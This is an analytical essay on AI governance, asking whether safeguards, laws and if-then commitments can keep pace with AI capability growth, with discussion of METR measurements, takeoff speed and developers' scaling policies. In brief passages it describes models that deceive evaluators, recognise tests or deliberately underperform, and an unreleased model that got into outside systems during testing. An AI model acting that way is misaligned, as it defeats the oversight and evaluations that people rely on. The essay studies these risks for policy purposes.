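# Gradual and sudden responses to transformative AI: can rules and safeguards keep pace with capability?

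## What it means for responses to keep pace with AI

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Several companies are trying to build it, and each new generation of their models can do things the last one could not. Some of these abilities are dangerous. A model that helps a company find flaws in its software can also help a thief find them. Companies and governments respond with safeguards and laws, but these take time to design, agree on and enforce, and the models keep improving in the meantime. Can safeguards and laws get stricter as quickly as AI improves?

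A *countermeasure* is any technical safeguard, company practice, law or social adaptation that reduces harm from AI. Examples include a filter that blocks requests for help with a cyberattack, a licensing statute, and bank staff's habit of phoning a customer back before acting on a voice message. A *proportionate response* becomes stricter in step with what AI systems can do, placing heavier duties on more capable systems. The *response lag* is the time between a capability or danger appearing and a working countermeasure being in force. A law that a parliament has passed but no agency yet enforces does not end the lag.

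People have to notice a new capability before they can respond to it, and noticing takes time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in hours of work for a human expert, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. A single evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Since May 2026, METR has also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its existing set of tasks. Long tasks are hard to supply. The set introduced in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Evaluators are therefore slow to respond too, because they must keep building harder tests for models that have outgrown the old ones.

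### Continuous progress can still be fast

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures its speed by the calendar time between those two points, while other writers use economic growth or the automation of jobs. According to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, Bostrom cares about speed because a slow takeoff would give humanity time to coordinate and to work out how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A *discontinuity*, by contrast, is a jump in capability far larger than the earlier trend would predict.

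Progress can be continuous and still fast, though people often assume that progress without jumps must be slow. The blogger Scott Alexander compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous, in that any point is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but too steep for any sensible person to want to ski down. He was describing a 2023 forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI improves without any sudden break but takes only about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. A legislature that started work at the 20% mark and needed two years would finish about a year before AI could do every job.

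The term "slow takeoff" has added to the confusion. For years it was the usual name for a continuous takeoff. Raemon (2024), in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, objected that a continuous takeoff could well be faster in calendar time than a sudden one. If AI improves steadily, each generation helps to build the next, whereas a sudden breakthrough implies that AI contributed little to AI research until near the end. Raemon only weakly expects this, but worries more firmly that policy makers will hear "slow" and conclude that they have plenty of time. One reader replied that "slow takeoff" had seemed a reason for optimism because they took it to mean there would be time to fix things.

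Continuous progress and slow progress help people design countermeasures in different ways. If progress is continuous, next year's systems will resemble this year's, so people can learn something about them from today's tests, accidents and near misses. Slow progress gives people time to use what they learn. A regulator facing continuous but fast progress may understand the problem well and still fail to finish the rules in time. Progress could also jump unexpectedly and then stall for a decade, which would give the regulator ample time to catch up, provided that the jump itself did no irreparable damage.

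### How far AI moves during the response lag

A small calculation helps to show how lag and speed interact. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose that some index of AI capability doubles every *d* months, and that a response takes *L* months from the first sign of a problem to a countermeasure in force. When the response takes effect, the index has grown by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*)

The table gives this factor for a few values. Three months might be enough for a company to change how it screens requests to its models, and two years would be fast for a government to pass a major law.

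| Response lag (*L*) | Index doubles every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 12 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 24 months | 4 | 16 | 256 |

The factor depends only on the ratio of the lag, *L*, to the doubling time, *d*. If AI starts to improve twice as fast, lawmakers have to work twice as fast to keep the factor the same. If they carry on as before, the factor is squared, rising from 16 to 256 in the bottom row. Rules fall further behind only if *L* lengthens or *d* shrinks. With a steady doubling time of one year and a steady lag of two years, the models in use are always four times as capable, on the index, as the ones the rule-makers considered.

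The growth factor depends far more on which stretch of the record is extrapolated than on ordinary measurement error. In METR's January 2026 data, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, every 131 days counting only from 2023, and every 89 days counting only from 2024. With a two-year lag, those doubling times give growth factors of roughly 13, 48 and 300. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error in a six-month doubling time would shift the two-year factor from 16 to somewhere between 12 and 22. The choice of tasks has a larger effect. When METR revised its task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

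The doubling time, *d*, can also shrink while a response is under way. In November 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study she was discussing, reported in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that capability at the AI company Anthropic had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. She added that most of the continuing speed-up probably came from AI doing AI research. If *d* falls from six months to three halfway through a two-year response, the index doubles twice in the first year and four times in the second. It ends up 64 times higher, while a planner who assumed the starting pace would have expected 16 times.

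The finding comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had deep access to the company, but Anthropic had the right to redact and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the finding on trust. METR's range is also wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues noted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They still moved their forecasts earlier, and all of them now think that in 2027 an AI system will probably become so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human team working without AI. Their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If it is right, a two-year response that began in December 2026 would take effect at least a year after that.

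The acceleration might then feed on itself, in what researchers call an *intelligence explosion*. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the finding as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold back progress.

### What the calculation leaves out

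The formula describes an index, which need not move in step with the danger people care about. The index is an imperfect guide even to ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A doubling at one point on the scale may therefore represent a much smaller gain in ability than a doubling at another.

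METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the task lengths that forecasters extrapolate from such benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google reported for real work at their own companies. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. The exact multiples are uncertain because Naam had to convert scores on a different index into time horizons.

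METR's newer results are consistent with the direction of the gap. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues extended the test to longer, more open-ended tasks, including designing new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although the newest models had improved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

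For some harms, this probably gives rule-makers more time than the table suggests. Mass unemployment, for example, depends on AI coping with messy jobs, and the benchmark overstates what models can do there. Breaking into computers is more like the benchmark's tasks, with a clear goal and a quick signal of success, so the gap gives less reason to expect extra time.

Danger can also rise faster than the index. Suppose an attack requires twenty steps in a row, and one failure ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the whole attack about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. An attack that usually failed would become a routine threat to defenders after a modest, continuous improvement in the per-step score.

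Rule-makers can write rules for the systems they expect rather than the ones that already exist. If they expect the capability index to double every six months and need two years to put rules in place, they can design for systems 16 times higher on the index. However, the rules then depend on a forecast. If the index doubles every three months instead, it will have grown by a factor of 256, and the rules will fall short by a factor of 16. If it doubles every twelve months, the rules will suit systems four times higher on the index than any that exist, and people will bear the burden of protection they do not yet need. Rule-makers can reduce this dependence by having stricter duties begin when a model reaches a *capability threshold*, a defined level of ability. They then go through the long process of drafting and agreement only once, at the start, and later steps wait only on measurement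 and enforcement.

### Three positions

Some people want to tighten rules as AI becomes more capable. They think that countermeasures work best when they respond to real systems and observed problems, and that institutions can shorten *L* enough to make this possible. Others want to act before the evidence is in, because they expect that once a danger is obvious to everyone, the response lag will be longer than the time left to prevent it. A third group wants to slow the technology itself by *pacing*, which means deliberately delaying when anyone builds AI of a given capability, without halting all development. In the formula, they would lengthen *d* because they doubt that anyone can shorten *L* enough.

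A person can hold more than one of these views, for instance favouring gradual rules for today's chatbots and early action against systems that could automate AI research. Much of the disagreement is about facts. The shape of AI progress determines how much warning there will be and how long it will last. The length of the lag depends on how governments react to growing problems. Evidence on this comes partly from the history of earlier dangerous technologies and partly from what companies and governments have done about AI since 2023. People must still judge when better evidence is worth the time it takes to collect, a question these facts inform but do not settle.

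## The case for tightening rules step by step as AI grows more powerful

Supporters of a proportionate response usually predict that governments, companies and the public will tighten the rules as AI becomes more powerful, and recommend that they do so. They recommend it partly because they think that rules written far ahead of the evidence cause harm themselves. Someone can accept the recommendation and still doubt that any government will carry it out. By 2026, two of its best-known defenders had come close to that view.

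### Will society respond in proportion?

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett defended the prediction by attacking what he called the assumption of an inattentive humanity. He had noticed that stories about AI disaster tend to show a society that ignores the warning signs. In one of them, someone uses an AI model to create a virus that kills about a thousand people, and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Barnett agreed with a reader who found this hard to believe. People understand oil spills and do not expect each one to be worse than the last, but a disaster involving a strange technology that gets stronger every year would make them wonder what was coming next.

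Barnett gave three reasons to expect a serious response. First, people think ahead and often listen to experts. Second, AI capabilities will grow visibly over years, which gives researchers time to show how particular models fail. Third, people naturally care about safety because they want to stay alive, even if they have no theory of AI. The second reason conflicts with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 argument that no event would ever serve as a fire alarm for advanced AI.

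Barnett's evidence came from 2023, when the White House issued an executive order on AI, Britain hosted a summit on AI safety, Congress held a hearing and scientists published open letters. All this happened when AI had done little damage and had barely affected the economy. These events are good evidence that people were paying attention, but weaker evidence about binding rules, because governments can hold a summit far more easily than they can pass a law that companies will fight. The years since 2023 are a better test of the prediction.

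He also forecast a 60% to 90% chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt safety regulations with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. A deceptive model behaves well during tests but pursues other goals when it is not being tested. Under such rules, a company might have to observe the model in a simulated world or have a second model check its answers for lies. It might alter the numbers inside the model to make it less guarded and then question it, or search those numbers for hidden motives. It might also make many slightly different copies of the model, in the hope that an honest one would expose the others.

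Barnett did not claim that any of these methods was foolproof, so the forecast could come true while deceptive models still passed the tests. The deadline is also generous, since a law passed in 2034 would count as a success. If AI overtakes the best human research teams in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, that law would come seven years after the systems it was most needed for.

Barnett expected rules to come anyway, so he worried less about missing rules than about hasty ones. He pointed to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998 to stop piracy. The act banned people from breaking digital locks even when they infringed no copyright, and critics say it discouraged security research. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see a similar danger for AI. For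 example, a law might label all AI in insurance or hiring as high-risk, even though one insurance system decides claims and another only turns scanned pages into text.

These warnings are fair, but they do not clearly favour waiting. Legislators write hasty laws when something has just gone wrong and voters want action. A government that drafts a careful law early may be less likely to pass a bad one in a panic.

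### Small steps and spare computing power

The recommendation rests first on *iterative deployment*, which means releasing a series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, and using the lessons from each to make the next safer. Its supporters believe that laboratory tests miss too much. Narayanan and Kapoor note that when Microsoft's Bing chatbot became erratic in long conversations, its developers had evidently not expected anyone to go beyond a handful of turns. A more serious case is the tool that the health software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the tool had relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

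This way of learning requires failures that people can survive and trace to their cause. Cars are a favourable example because investigators can usually tell what went wrong in a crash, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms have done and regulators have been slow to act. Some uses of AI will resemble cars, but others will resemble social media, and people may still disagree about the effects of those uses after years of deployment.

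Some supporters of small steps go further and argue that holding AI back now could make it more dangerous later. They worry about a *compute overhang*, which is computing power that developers could use to train AI but have not yet. Suppose a government bans training runs above a certain size for two years, while factories keep making faster chips. When the ban ends, developers can jump straight to a much larger run, without anyone having built, tested or lived with the systems in between.

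Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, drew on this idea in 2023 when he argued that the safest path combined an early start with a slow takeoff. The idea rests on the judgement that time is more useful during takeoff than before it, because safety researchers learn more from a powerful system they can experiment on than from one they have to imagine, and legislators and the public respond better to something they can see.

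Suppose developers would need three years to get from today's systems to some dangerous level of capability, releasing intermediate models along the way. Suppose also that after a two-year ban, a stock of unused chips would let them cover the same ground in two years. The ban would then delay the dangerous level by one year, from year three to year four, but people would have only two years with the intermediate models instead of three. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much more a year with intermediate models is worth than a year under the ban, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

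The overhang argument also applies to fewer policies than it first appears. It counts against a ban that caps training while chips accumulate and then ends all at once, but a government could also limit chips or raise the cap in stages. And a company that uses the argument to justify training now cannot easily use it to justify buying more chips, since those add to the computing power available later. Altman's preferred combination of an early start and a slow takeoff may not be possible, either. Developers have some control over when takeoff begins, but its pace depends largely on the technology. An early start followed by a fast takeoff would leave everyone with less time to prepare beforehand and less time to respond once it began.

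### Why better AI may change society slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor look to slow adoption for extra time. They call AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are, meaning that it can transform society, but only as fast as people and institutions can absorb it. Narayanan's lecture *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026) divides this process into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn the models into products, some people begin to use the products, and finally organisations rebuild themselves around them, a last stage that takes decades.

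Electricity is the main example. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, because belts and gears still carried power from one central machine. The large gains came about forty years later, after owners had rearranged whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

Other obstacles slow the adoption of AI. Regulators already demand proof of safety in medicine, aviation and other dangerous fields. Much workplace knowledge is not written down, so a model cannot simply read it. Reliability has also lagged behind ability. An AI agent that scores 70% on a test might complete the same 70% of tasks correctly every time, or it might fail unpredictably on three in ten attempts at any task. A business can use only the first kind of agent. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies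 had released over roughly two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

If this is right, a sudden advance in the laboratory need not cause a sudden shock outside it, and regulators can deal with each dangerous use as it appears. For example, American markets adopted new circuit breakers that halt trading after the 2010 "flash crash", which many people blamed partly on automated trading. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the two authors, objects that this reasoning is too quick to infer the nature of the technology from the pace of its effects. The effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that does not show they will keep doing so.

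The obstacles that slow AI adoption do not slow criminal misuse. A hospital needs years to adopt AI safely, but a criminal with a capable model needs no committee, training scheme or regulator's approval. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, accepts this. It relies on slow diffusion to support its view of jobs and the economy, but its view of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society has prepared.

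Their confidence in human control depends partly on their belief that AI will not do much better than people assisted by AI. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. That prediction now looks fragile. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of professionals beat the best AI systems by 20 points in spring 2025. By summer 2026 the two sides were tied, Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

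In his lecture, Narayanan also added a condition that the original essay lacked. In 2025 he and his co-author wrote that their argument for slow effects would hold however much progress in AI methods sped up. In 2026 he called the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, makes future effects look very different from past ones. He still denied that a laboratory success could suddenly put everyone out of work, since a new medicine, for instance, would still need clinical trials that can take 10 to 15 years. He made the case again in October on The Ezra Klein Show episode *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

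In August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor reported early evidence from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, according to *At a glance*, a guide to their essays. But METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI can speed up research without being able to do all of it. If AI research accelerates gradually, policymakers may never see a single event that shows the exception now applies.

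### Strengthening society instead of restricting AI

If attackers can move quickly, a proportionate response has to include defences against them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between two ways to reduce harm. A government or company can change which AI systems exist and who can use them, or it can take the systems as given and change the rest of society so that the systems do less damage. The paper calls this second approach *adaptation*.

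One example of adaptation is a company's response to a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to its staff, hoping to steal its secrets. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by making employees' names and contact details hard to find. It can make the attack less likely to work by training staff to spot such emails and letting very few people open sensitive files. It can also limit the damage from a successful theft by storing false documents among the real ones, so that the thief cannot tell which to trust.

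Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement restrictions because they expect restrictions to become less effective. In 2020, the computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models that used more computing power than GPT-3. A government that wants to oversee everyone who can build a system of a given ability therefore has to oversee more people every year, who may eventually include private citizens.

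Narayanan and Kapoor are more hostile to restrictions. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) argued that even AI's developers do not know what their systems will be able to do, and that this could justify extraordinary government action, including bans on selling products that are too dangerous. In response, Narayanan and Kapoor set out three features that make an intervention extraordinary: it acts on harms that people expect but have not yet seen; it burdens people who did not cause the harm, such as a company whose customer commits a crime; and it bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through emergency powers. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification needs to be.

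They also doubt that such measures would achieve much. They estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by a few months at most. A restriction would therefore delay wide access to a capability by only a few months, and a leak or a cheaper way to train models could eliminate even that delay. They would rather work on *resilience*, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Software companies defeated computer worms by paying people to report flaws, automating their testing and distributing repairs faster, not by restricting access to computers.

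In practice the two camps disagree less than this suggests. A few months can matter a great deal if defenders get to use the new model first and fix the flaws it finds. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing powerful models in stages for that reason, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. But schools, hospitals and small government agencies cannot all rebuild their security in a few months, so to be ready they have to start before the dangerous model exists. Here supporters of a proportionate response are asking for action ahead of the evidence, though that action would be useful even if the danger never came.

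Narayanan and Kapoor are not confident that the US government will build resilience, and they describe its record as underwhelming. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They blame vetoes and procedures that have built up over decades. Barnett had expected a society alert to the danger to act on it. His reasons barely apply to a government that sees the danger but can't get measures through.

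### Which parts of the case need slow progress?

Barnett expects capabilities to grow "continuously and noticeably over years". This combines two assumptions, and either could be wrong without the other. The table shows how well each main part of the case would hold up if only one of them were true.

| Part of the case | Progress is continuous but fast | Progress jumps, then stalls |
|---|---|---|
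| Learning about the next model from the current one | Works if testing takes less time than building the next model | Fails at the jump, then works again |
| Passing and enforcing new laws | Falls behind, unless legislators prepared them in advance | Too late for the jump, then catches up |
| Slow adoption by businesses and public services | Still gives regulators time | Still gives regulators time |
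| Strengthening hospitals, power grids and software | Falls behind if attackers' tools improve faster than the repairs | Too late for the jump, then catches up |

Slow adoption is the only part of the case that holds in both columns, and it protects against harms that come from organisations using AI, such as job losses or bad medical decisions. The rest of the case works only if progress is slow compared with the time it takes to respond, or if people prepare early. The overhang argument does not show that progress will be slow, because smoother progress can still be fast.

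A model's behaviour could also change abruptly while its scores on a capability index rose steadily, for example once it could recognise a test and hide what it was doing. Barnett replies that evidence will build up first. Researchers can deliberately train deceptive models, show how hard they are to catch, and so persuade regulators to demand more. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise regard deception as an engineering problem, and note that defenders can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help. Both replies assume that weaker models will be caught deceiving people before a stronger one does so successfully and with serious consequences.

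Barnett conceded that this might not happen. Making AI systems pursue the goals people intend could prove so difficult that no normal amount of regulation would be enough, even with excellent advisers. The world would then have to stop development immediately and indefinitely. In 2023 he saw no strong evidence for this, but he did not rule it out. He also thought society might by default neglect the risk that the values of AI systems could drift over the long term, away from anything people would endorse. Bernardi and colleagues similarly concede that adaptation may fall short, because AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them and some of the damage may be permanent.

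Supporters of gradual rules rely on being able to change course if AI becomes hard to control. Narayanan and Kapoor sort their proposals by how they would fare in that situation, and they admit that some, including the open release of models, could make matters worse. They recommend pursuing these proposals cautiously for now, while governments become better prepared to switch. Open release is harder to reverse than a regulation, because a government cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

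## Safeguards triggered by measured capabilities

Making safeguards rise with capability requires deciding which safeguard each ability calls for, preferably before any model has that ability. The main attempt to do this is the *if-then commitment*, in which a developer commits to having safeguard Y in place if a model can do X, and to delaying the model if Y is not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He hoped it would appeal to people who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive. Those who expect such models next year can expect strong safeguards soon, while those who expect them in fifty years, or never, agree to little more than the cost of testing.

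### From a threat to a safeguard

Karnofsky's worked example starts with the threat that an AI model could take the place of an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such weapons, and very few of those want to. A model that could guide a novice through the work would make that knowledge available to anyone with access to the model.

The developer then defines a capability threshold for the threat. Karnofsky imagines an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant experience. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage.

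Nobody can directly test whether a model helps people carry out a chemical or biological attack, because the volunteers would have to make and release the weapon. Researchers can give them similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute, but such studies are slow and expensive. Most testers therefore ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. Answering these questions is easier than advising an attacker, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to manage the harder task. These tests can therefore help rule out a danger, but a good score does not establish that a model is dangerous.

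Testers have to look for a model's best performance, since better prompts, extra training or new tools may bring out abilities that a simple test misses. Tests can also overstate a model's abilities if the model has already seen the answers in its training data.

Because tests are imprecise, the developer leaves a margin and acts when a model seems close to the threshold. In Karnofsky's example, the developer must then ensure that determined users reliably fail to get the dangerous advice, and that terrorists are very unlikely to steal the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model, or even store it.

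Karnofsky recommends this method only for a small number of distinct catastrophes that people can foresee and prevent. Harm that builds up through many small incidents may be too hard to specify in advance, and he thinks people may do better to watch for it and react.

### One threshold in practice

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted the design in September 2023. The current rules are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. A model crosses the lower of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. Anthropic gives no figure for how much help counts as significant.

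Anthropic (2026) reported that by February 2026 Claude models were passing most of the biology tests it could run quickly. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A large trial that Anthropic supported in a working laboratory also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

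Anthropic's policy has been to apply safeguards in doubtful cases, and it switched on this set in May 2025. These safeguards include *classifiers*, separate AI systems that read what users type and what the model writes, and block dangerous content. Trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, and it has tightened security to make the model's weights harder to steal. This is a fair success for the method. The company built better classifiers because its policy required them, and it found the burden reasonable.

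The higher threshold concerns new kinds of weapon. A model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhD graduates could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists worldwide who could otherwise lead the work. Anthropic recommends that every leading developer then adopt safeguards that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat, with security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Its firm commitment for its own models is weaker. It will extend protections at least as strong as the existing ones to more uses, and advise policymakers on how to detect the most worrying threats.

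### A staircase over a curve

Capability rises more or less smoothly, while these safeguards tighten in steps, at set capability thresholds. Between thresholds the safeguards stay the same as models improve, so a model just below a threshold has the least protection relative to what it can do. Adding a margin brings each step forward, which keeps the safeguards ahead of capability.

The margin depends on the response lag and the speed of progress. Suppose a company tests its models every three months and needs nine months to build the next safeguard. In the worst case, a model passes the warning level just after a test, and the safeguard is ready 12 months later. The warning level therefore has to be below the dangerous level by the amount the capability index grows in those 12 months.

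The table shows what happens to a company that has chosen a fourfold margin.

| Index doubles every | Margin the company needs | Time its fourfold margin allows | How long it must hold the model back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 times | 24 months | No delay |
| 6 months | 4 times | 12 months | No delay |
| 3 months | 16 times | 6 months | 6 months |

If the index doubles every six months, a fourfold margin gives the company the year it needs to prepare the safeguard. If progress then speeds up and the index doubles every three months, the company has to hold the model back for six months or run it that long without the safeguard. The promise to wait therefore makes up for a bad forecast. Planning can shorten the wait. Karnofsky expected companies to forecast when their models would reach a threshold and hire people in time, and Anthropic reported that it had to expand its security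 and safety teams greatly to have a reasonable chance of being ready.

All of this assumes that the tests can detect when a model passes the warning level. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, including some that resemble AI research. The model solved several that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results looked roughly in line with the trend. The trend is reasonable evidence about a model that follows it, but thresholds matter most when a model jumps ahead of the trend, and a test that is nearly too easy for the model is a poor way to detect such a jump.

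A model may also do worse on tests on purpose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that the company's models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. Even an accurate result can go out of date without any change to the weights, because developers keep finding ways to get better performance from a finished model.

A sudden improvement can leave a model without adequate safeguards even when the tests work. If a model crosses two thresholds between one test and the next, the company needs two sets of safeguards at once, with no warning for either, and may not know what the higher set should contain. In 2023 Anthropic described its second and third safety levels in detail but left the fourth and higher levels largely undefined, because it hoped to learn more as models advanced. A model that skipped the third level would have needed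 safeguards that nobody had designed.

The safeguards may also not be ready. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with a "High" capability before releasing it, and those of a model at the "Critical" level during development as well. In August 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model got into outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests. The company tightened its controls, paused its largest planned training run of that kind and began to rewrite the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed a model, Astra, as Critical for the first time. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had been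 testing for this ability, but it learned that the safeguards around its tests were too weak only after an incident.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic modelled its original safety levels loosely on the US government's rules for handling dangerous germs. It wrote that the scheme "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, a passage later quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the promise to pause as covering both development and release.

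OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The first version of OpenAI's framework set explicit limits. If a model's risk after safeguards was above "medium", the company could not release it, and if the risk was above "high", it could not develop the model further. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework left more to the company's judgement. It named *critical capability levels* and listed security and release measures of varying strictness, but did not say which measures each level required. If a model reached a level before suitable measures were ready, the company would stop work on it or add other protections.

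On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise. It gave three reasons. First, the tests were too ambiguous to persuade other companies and governments that a danger had arrived. Second, politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the US government had made little progress on safety. Third, the company doubted that it could meet its highest safety levels alone. RAND had described the strictest of its own five security levels, meant to stop the world's most capable hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

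It also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer study the most advanced models. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported.

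The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. Many now expected Anthropic to make some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business. He also asked why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep.

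The argument about careless competitors has some force. Karnofsky anticipated it in 2024, when he suggested that early commitments include an escape clause letting a company stop complying if a rival that ignored the rules was close to building a more capable model. But Anthropic acted before that had happened. It says in its current policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

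Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has, or is about to have, a model that can largely automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. It also intends to follow its own industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In a close race against less careful companies, when competition leaves the least time for safety work, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

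Critics also worry that companies will keep moving the thresholds. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers what commitments someone would have written in 2020. They might well have called for a pause once an AI model appeared to deceive people or to fake agreement with its developers' aims. Models have since done these things, or come close, and the post concludes that companies should honour the commitments they would have made. However, people in 2020 may have been wrong about which behaviour was dangerous, and companies need to be able to correct such mistakes as they learn more. Even so, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has raised a threshold because it has learned something or because the old one was about to restrict it.

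### From fixed safeguards to safety cases

In response to ambiguous thresholds, Anthropic now recommends that developers whose models cross a threshold make a strong argument, by whatever means they choose, that those models are safe. It says it cannot specify in advance which tests or safeguards the most advanced models will need.

A document that makes such an argument in full is called a *safety case*. It uses structured reasoning and evidence to argue that a given system is acceptably safe in a given use. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. Anthropic acknowledges that this flexibility has a drawback, since two companies may have very different ideas of a strong argument. It thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are good enough.

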